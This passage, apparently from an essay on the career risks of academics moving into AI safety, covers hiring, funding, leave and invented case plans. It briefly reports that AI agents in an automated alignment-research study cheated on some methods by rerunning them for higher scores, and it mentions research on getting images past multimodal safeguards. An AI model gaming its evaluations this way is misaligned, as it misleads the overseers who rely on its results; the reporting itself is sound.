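Other departments avoid the word "safety" in their descriptions. University of Arizona's *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence (Tenure Track)* (2025) describes several posts in AI and cybersecurity, or in trustworthy, explainable or fair AI. Stony Brook University's *Assistant/Associate Professor* is for trustworthy AI in the era of large language models, and University of Georgia's *Hiring Tenure-Track Assistant Professor Positions* includes a post in AI security. A postdoc who studies adversarial attacks fits most of these adverts, and one who studies interpretability fits several. Someone who works on scheming would do better in broad AI searches, where she competes with everyone else in machine learning.

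There are many of these broad searches. The Whiting School hired 22 tenure-track faculty in AI in one year, towards a planned total of 150 new professors. Washington University in St. Louis has promised more than 30 posts over three years (*AI Faculty Cluster Hire*), and Tufts University expects five at a new AI institute (*Open Positions*). None of these programmes is mainly about safety, but safety researchers can apply to them.

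In a survey by the American Economic Association (2025), 29.7% of economics chairs said their department was under a faculty hiring freeze. Across all subjects, tenure-track numbers at US colleges still grew by 7% in 2025, according to Higher Ed Dive (2026). In computing, however, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% that year at the 89 departments that reported throughout, and every tenure-track rank shrank in the same year for the first time since at least 2020.

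Departments told the Computing Research Association that they expected 11.5% more assistant professors within a year. That looks optimistic, because universities hire computer scientists largely to teach, and the association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* shows that new bachelor's enrolment fell by 12.9%. Computational Complexity (2025), a blog on theoretical computer science, predicted that weaker technology hiring would lead to fewer students and then fewer faculty posts. It also noted that many departments are adding AI degrees, so AI posts may decline less than others.

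### How good is the fallback?

A postdoc who gets no faculty offer can usually take a company research post instead, as a reader of Krueger's essay pointed out. Another option is a university research post, such as the one-year position at the Center for Human-Compatible AI that UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) advertises for $124,200 to $156,000. A nonprofit or a government institute might suit someone who wants to stay in safety but not to teach.

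Industry jobs are a less reliable fallback for many foreign researchers. About half of the computer science doctorates in the Taulbee figures went to people who weren't US or Canadian residents. In the United States, companies generally have to enter a yearly lottery for H-1B work visas, but universities are exempt. A foreign postdoc who doesn't get a faculty post may therefore have a good offer from a company without being sure of a visa to accept it.

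The job may also have little to do with safety. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, an earlier survey, quotes one former fellow who had become a postdoc on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. Two others were on the team that does the initial training of Anthropic's models, though one described the work as partly alignment. These may be good outcomes for the researchers, but they count for less to a PI who moved her lab to increase the number of people working on safety.

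### Students who leave before they finish

Companies and nonprofits can also hire students before they graduate. There seems to be no published count of how often this happens in safety groups, but the gap in pay and the wish to work on the best models are strong incentives to leave early, though Transformer reports that some company employees have little more access than academics do.

A fellowship can be a student's first step out of academia. The autumn 2026 MATS programme lasts ten weeks, from late September to early December, when a student would normally be at her university. It pays $5,000 a month, covers housing and meals, and provides another $8,000 a month for computing. Some students will return with a paper and useful contacts, while others will impress a mentor from a company and get a job offer.

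When a student leaves early, the PI loses the most productive part of the doctorate. For example, an assistant professor might recruit her first safety student in year 1 and lose him to a company at the end of year 3. At the $100,000 a year assumed earlier, she would have spent $300,000 on training him, and he would have just started to do research quickly. A replacement who arrives in year 4 needs time for courses and is unlikely to publish before her tenure file closes in year 5. If she has only three students, the group may lose a third of its output shortly before her tenure decision.

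When a student leaves, the unspent salary stays in the professor's grant. She can use it to hire someone, but perhaps nobody else in the group can run the experiments she promised. If the funder pays by milestone, as the UK AI Security Institute does, the payments could stop until she finds a replacement. Her next application is also harder if the student never finishes a half-written paper.

A student or postdoc who leaves for a company could finish their work for the group from the new job, but the employer may leave them no time. Their new work will probably add nothing to the group's record, and company limits on publishing may make it harder for them to return to academia later.

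When a third-year student leaves a PhD program to join Anthropic's safety team, a donor who wants more people working on safety may be pleased, but a tenure committee that counts completed doctorates will see one fewer. The PI may also benefit, since a former student inside a company can suggest collaborations and recommend the PI's other students.

Krueger's "quick estimate" in *AI x-risk reduction* is that a professor produces about ten new researchers in five years and someone in industry about three. Ten seems high if it means doctorates, because in the Taulbee data the median department awards about 0.45 a year per tenure-track professor, or a little over two in five years. A popular safety group could produce more, and Krueger may have been counting postdocs, master's students and people who leave early. But a new professor's first doctoral students will barely have finished after five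 years.

### Can AI agents do a junior researcher's work?

A typical first project for a safety student is to find a training method that reduces a known problem in language models, such as flattery or lying. AI agents can now do some of this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on ten such problems. For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, retrained a small model for about 30 minutes at a time and shared their results.

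Each benchmark was scored by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. On all ten problems, the agents' leading method beat the original model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen.

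Chen and colleagues asked 28 people to propose methods. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, about as long as a third-year PhD student. Each had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents cost about $130 in model fees over that time, not counting chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

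The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues say. The people submitted one idea each time and could not test or improve it, whereas students writing a thesis can do both. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved the model and passed the checks for damage, though some might have done so after a day of adjustments. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and Anthropic sells the model they tested.

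One result should still worry students. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the human ideas made no difference. The human ideas were not especially original either. A language model that rated novelty gave the human ideas for reducing flattery 36 points and the agents' ordinary winning method 39.

The agents depended on good benchmarks, which somebody has to build. Chen and colleagues see a division of labour in which people choose or create the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what they find. They warn that the results may not extend to research that is hard to check, failures that nobody has noticed yet, or problems that appear only when an AI system works on its own for days. People also have to watch the agents, since 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods involved cheating, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score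 by chance.

A small empirical project therefore keeps more of its value if it finds a new problem or a way to measure one. In the invented vision group, a student who retrains a model to lie less would compete directly with the agents, while one who discovers a new way that models mislead people and builds a test for it would give the agents something to work on. The second project is harder to plan and may not produce a paper every year.

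The three people in this section have different amounts to lose. The postdoc already has her papers, and the vision student will have several before employers adjust. The new student has her whole thesis ahead of her, and by 2032 a hiring committee may give little credit for experiments that an agent can run overnight. She can use agents too, since almost any university group can afford them at about $4 an hour each. But every other applicant can do the same, so employers may no longer learn much about her from a long list of small papers.

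## Which ways of making the move reduce the risk?

The best-supported of the usual advice to academics who change field is to move in short steps, though the evidence comes from scientists in general. Keeping some of the old research going protects a group's grants but may reduce its output. The case for taking leave, holding a joint post or getting written expectations from a department chair rests on a few individual careers and common sense. Nobody appears to have compared safety researchers who followed any of this advice with those who did not.

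### Start close to the old subject

A group can reduce the risk by starting with a topic that mainstream reviewers already accept, such as robustness, interpretability, evaluation or security. Hill's results support this, because the citation penalty grows the further researchers move from their earlier work.

Geoffrey Irving, who left DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and became its chief scientist, describes a range of risks in *Reflections on AISI* that could help a newcomer choose what to work on. The range starts with dangers that exist today, such as people using AI to make biological weapons. Companies agree on this threat and have built safeguards, which researchers can test by attacking them. Loss of control over AI systems is more contested. When AISI began to study it, no developer had defences in place, so its researchers had to simulate defences before attacking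 them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors to guard against it, which should make the subject easier to defend to a sceptical reviewer.

A vision group that starts by attacking existing safeguards doesn't have to persuade anyone that the danger is real, and it can move on to research on loss of control later. The main drawback is competition from the many other groups that can do the same work and, increasingly, from AI agents.

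### Co-authors, money and the size of the first step

Working with an established safety researcher or winning a grant may not be enough protection, because neither collaboration nor funding removed the pivot penalty in Hill's data. Starting with a safety topic close to the group's current work might help more, because the change of field is smaller.

Hill's measure compares a paper only with the researcher's work from the previous three years, so someone who moves gradually is compared with work that has already shifted partway. Suppose, to simplify, that a researcher's old papers cite only vision research and that her safety papers will cite only safety research. If she moves all at once, her first safety paper has a pivot size of 1. If she first writes papers that cite both literatures equally, their similarity to her old papers is 50 × 100 / (70.7 × 100), or 0.71, so their pivot size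 is 0.29. After three years of such papers, a pure safety paper also has a pivot size of only 0.29.

Few assistant professors can spend three years on the middle stage. If one takes the next step when mixed papers supply only half of her recent references, that step has a pivot size of 0.68. This is smaller than the pivot in a direct move, but she would be making most of the change closer to her tenure review.

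This arithmetic shows how the measure works, and real careers may go differently. The penalty could reflect the time it takes to learn a field, in which case mixed papers help because the author learns while writing them. It could also reflect the loss of readers who know her name, and mixed papers might then not interest readers in either field. The study of biomedicine, physics and chemistry that found an advantage for frequent short moves supports the first explanation, but that finding is also a correlation.

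A safety co-author can also help in ways that don't show up in citation data. For example, funders look at collaborators, and UK AISI judged every Alignment Project application partly on team capability.

Old contacts make it easier to find the right person. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, writes in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* that he works closely with the Alignment Research Center, which his former student Paul Christiano founded. A professor without such a connection may have to offer something first, such as a student's time or a method the safety group lacks.

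### Keep the old agenda and several funders

Aaronson kept doing quantum research when he started a safety group. Open Philanthropy funded the safety work, and he applied for several grants for the quantum work, though he worried about whether NSF could fund them. If one source fails, he may still get support from the other.

Keeping both subjects suits a junior professor less well, because Zeng links frequent switching early in a career to low productivity. She is better off keeping the old agenda as a fallback for a limited time, for example until the students already working on it graduate.

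Mixing public and private funders reduces the risk of losing all funding at once, because a foundation and a federal agency are unlikely to withdraw support for the same reason at the same time. It also means writing more proposals and reports, and arguing with the university over indirect costs.

### Write for a main conference

A group should submit a project to a main conference before any workshop that publishes formal proceedings, but submitting to other workshops first is usually better. Either way, the group should plan each project as a full paper and allow time for rejections.

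If a paper has a one-in-four chance of acceptance at each main conference and the results are independent, it has a 44% chance of being accepted within two attempts and a 58% chance within three. A group that needs one safety paper by a certain date should therefore leave time for at least three attempts, or have a second paper under way.

### Leave at a company or institute

A year's leave lets a professor learn the field without giving up her post. Aaronson was spending a year as a visiting scientist at OpenAI when Filan (2023) interviewed him about moving from quantum complexity to AI. He later won the Open Philanthropy grant, which Good Ventures lists as $1.65 million over three years. By then, two PhD students were working with him on safety.

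David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and statistician at the University of Toronto, led an alignment evaluations team at Anthropic during a sabbatical in 2023 and 2024, according to MATS's *David Duvenaud*. He now works mainly on how to keep states and institutions aligned with human interests once AI matches people's general abilities. The University of Toronto's *The Big Picture of LLM Dangerous Capability Evals* describes his work on tests for dangerous capabilities.

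Both men were established before they left, and their universities took them back. People whose leave didn't work out don't usually publish accounts of it, so these careers show that the route is possible but give little evidence of how often it works.

Leave can also be hard on a group. Sam Bowman began an extended research leave from New York University (NYU) in 2022 to work at Anthropic, and NYU said he was still advising research at the university but taking no new students. Bowman describes himself as on long-term leave and says he led the university's Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024. The group has survived, and NYU (2026) names him as a leader alongside two assistant professors, He He and Mengye Ren, and reports a $25,000 gift from Microsoft.

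The group's position within NYU may have helped. Its job ad, *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment*, also placed the new hire in three existing units, including a machine learning lab with 18 PIs and a language group with five. Students in a department with only one safety professor would have nobody comparable to turn to.

A professor on leave also gives up some control over her results. OpenAI never deployed the text-watermarking system Aaronson developed there, partly, he says, because it feared losing customers. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers and posts, and that this affected which projects people would attempt. An assistant professor should find out before she goes what she will be able to publish and whether her tenure clock stops, because a year without papers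 while the clock runs would be worse than the slow start the leave was meant to prevent.

### Joint posts and fellowships

Some professors hold two jobs. Schmidt Sciences lists Roger Grosse as an associate professor at Toronto and a member of Anthropic's alignment science team (*Roger Grosse*). David Krueger was a Cambridge professor and also a research director at the UK institute, according to the Center for AI Policy (*David Krueger*). Neither page explains how they divided their time or what they could publish. A joint post should help with access to models and with a gap in grants, but the students get less of the PI's attention.

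The Simons Foundation's Pivot Fellowship is the best-designed scheme for professors who change field, but it doesn't cover most moves into AI safety. It pays for a year of training with a mentor, who gets a $50,000 research fund. Fellows may then be invited to apply for up to $1.5 million over five years, plus indirect costs, according to the foundation's *Applications Open for Next Class of Pivot Fellows* (2026). Leave at a company normally doesn't offer both a mentor and a chance of later funding.

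The Simons Foundation's *Pivot Fellowship* is open to computer scientists, but the new field must be in the natural sciences or mathematics, and the applicant's university must approve a full year of leave. A mathematical project on AI might qualify, since Oregon State University's *Pivot Fellowship Request for Applications* mentions a physicist in an earlier class who was moving to deep learning. No similar fellowship seems to exist for established academics moving into AI safety.

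### Ask the chair for written expectations

A chair can clarify in a short letter or email which venues count, whether a foundation grant satisfies the funding requirement and who may write external letters. No study has tested whether this improves tenure outcomes, but asking takes little effort, and even a refusal to answer is useful information. The letter won't bind the college committee or the next chair, so it makes sense for the professor to keep it and ask again at her reappointment review.

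How an academic describes the move may matter as much. Bowman warned in a forum comment that "clumsy, arrogant presentations" of the basic arguments increasingly put academics off AI safety. A department chair will probably respond better to a research question and a publication plan than to a forecast of catastrophe. In *Diary of a Doomer*, however, Krueger recalls researchers hinting at their worries about extinction to see how others reacted, and he thinks this caution slowed acceptance of the risk.

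### Does hedging just produce relabelled work?

A group that picks only topics its old reviewers accept may end up doing the same work it would have done anyway and calling it safety. Krueger's account supports this objection. He says AI safety won respect in a "sanitized" form that left out extinction, and that most researchers took up alignment because it made language models useful. In his view, the popular methods did little to make AI trustworthy, and safety research became hard to tell apart from work that only made models more capable.

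In the debate on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, one commenter argued that the need to publish leads professors to choose problems they can study on current systems and finish quickly, and so to avoid the core difficulties. The post's author replied that the field needs academia's demand for well-defined problems. He accepted that some researchers would chase the measure instead of the goal, but thought that was better than being unable to measure much progress at all. SHAP and LIME, two well-known methods for explaining a model's predictions, were also raised as a counterexample because academics developed them.

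A reader raised the same objection with Aaronson, worried that theorists were reshaping their research to look important. He replied that theoretical computer science had laid the foundations of modern cryptography, so it was worth finding out whether it could help with alignment. He also cited an argument Ilya Sutskever made to him in 2022, that "we tried it and it worked" isn't good enough when the concern is safety. That argument gives theorists a reason to work on AI that they wouldn't have if they only wanted better models.

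The objection is right about groups that never move beyond the accepted topic they start with, and career incentives will tempt many to stay there. It is weaker against groups that use that topic to learn the field and then move on. Irving once thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, but he now calls that "a bad take" because company teams tend to pursue a narrow set of strategies. His experience suggests a way to tell the two kinds of group apart. Before each project, a PI can ask whether her group would have done it without moving into AI safety, and whether a company would do it anyway. If both answers are yes for two years running, she has probably only relabelled her existing research.

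### Case 1: an assistant professor in year 2

This case and the next two are invented. The first professor runs a vision lab with three students, faces a reappointment review in year 3, and has a tenure file that closes after year 5. Her main risks are too few papers and letter-writers who don't know her new work. Under the two-year dip in the earlier example, she would publish 2.5 fewer papers if she moved the whole lab at the start of year 2, and about 0.8 fewer if she moved only one of her three students.

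1. In the autumn, she asks the chair for written expectations and finds a safety researcher to work with.
2. She gives her newest student a question that uses the lab's skills, such as whether images can get past the safeguards of a model that reads both pictures and text. The other two students continue with vision.
3. The group submits the paper to NeurIPS in May. If reviewers reject it in September, the group revises it for ICML in January and has another decision by the end of year 3.
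4. If the work is going well, new students join the safety side and the older ones finish their vision theses. In year 4 she gives talks and meets possible letter-writers who aren't co-authors.

Two rejections alone shouldn't stop her, because 56% of papers would be rejected twice if each submission had a one-in-four chance of acceptance. She should stop if the second set of reviewers still point out basic methods her group doesn't know. By then she would have lost about one paper, and she could return to vision and try again after tenure.

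### Case 2: a tenured professor whose grant ends in 18 months

This professor's salary is safe, but her two students and a postdoc all depend on one grant. If new money again takes nine months to arrive, she has to submit a proposal by month 9 to avoid a gap in funding.

1. In month 1, she lists when each person's funding, thesis or contract ends. The students stay on the grant's subject, and she begins the safety work with her own time.
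2. In month 3, she sends NSF a proposal in her old field.
3. Over the next six months, she runs a pilot on an open-weight model with a safety collaborator.
4. In month 9, with the first panel's reviews in hand, she sends NSF a safety proposal. She also applies to any foundation or institute with an open call.
5. She recruits no safety students until she has a signed award.

If NSF's success rate in computing has fallen to about 8.5%, two NSF proposals and one application at the Alignment Project's success rate give her a 23% chance of an award. She should therefore expect a funding gap and ask the department early about teaching posts for her students. If she has no award by month 15, when the last NSF decision is due, she should stop expanding into safety and help the students finish in the old field. She can continue the safety work alone, and a year with few people depending on her may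 be the best time to take leave at an institute or company.

### Case 3: a postdoc a year from the job market

A vision postdoc who will apply for faculty posts next November risks having too little to show in either field.

1. Until January, she finishes the vision papers she has already drafted, since they will make up most of her application.
2. She joins one safety project in an established group, preferably one that needs her skills. It goes to ICML in January if it is ready, and otherwise to NeurIPS in May.
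3. In the spring, she presents the work at a workshop and asks her safety collaborator for a reference.
4. By June, she is also asking safety groups about a second postdoc. NYU's 2023 advert asked for four years of impactful research on "some relevant subject", along with familiarity with alignment and experimental language research. The Alignment Research Center has offered postdocs visits of about ten weeks all year round, which could fill part of that gap.
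5. In September, she writes her research statement around whatever conferences have accepted.

Her safety paper has about a 25% chance of being accepted before she applies if she submits it once, and about 44% if she submits it twice, so her application can't depend on it. If the safety project starts to delay a vision paper in the spring, she should put the project aside until her applications are in. If she has no accepted safety paper by September, she should apply as a vision researcher with a new interest in safety, and make the full move through a second postdoc.
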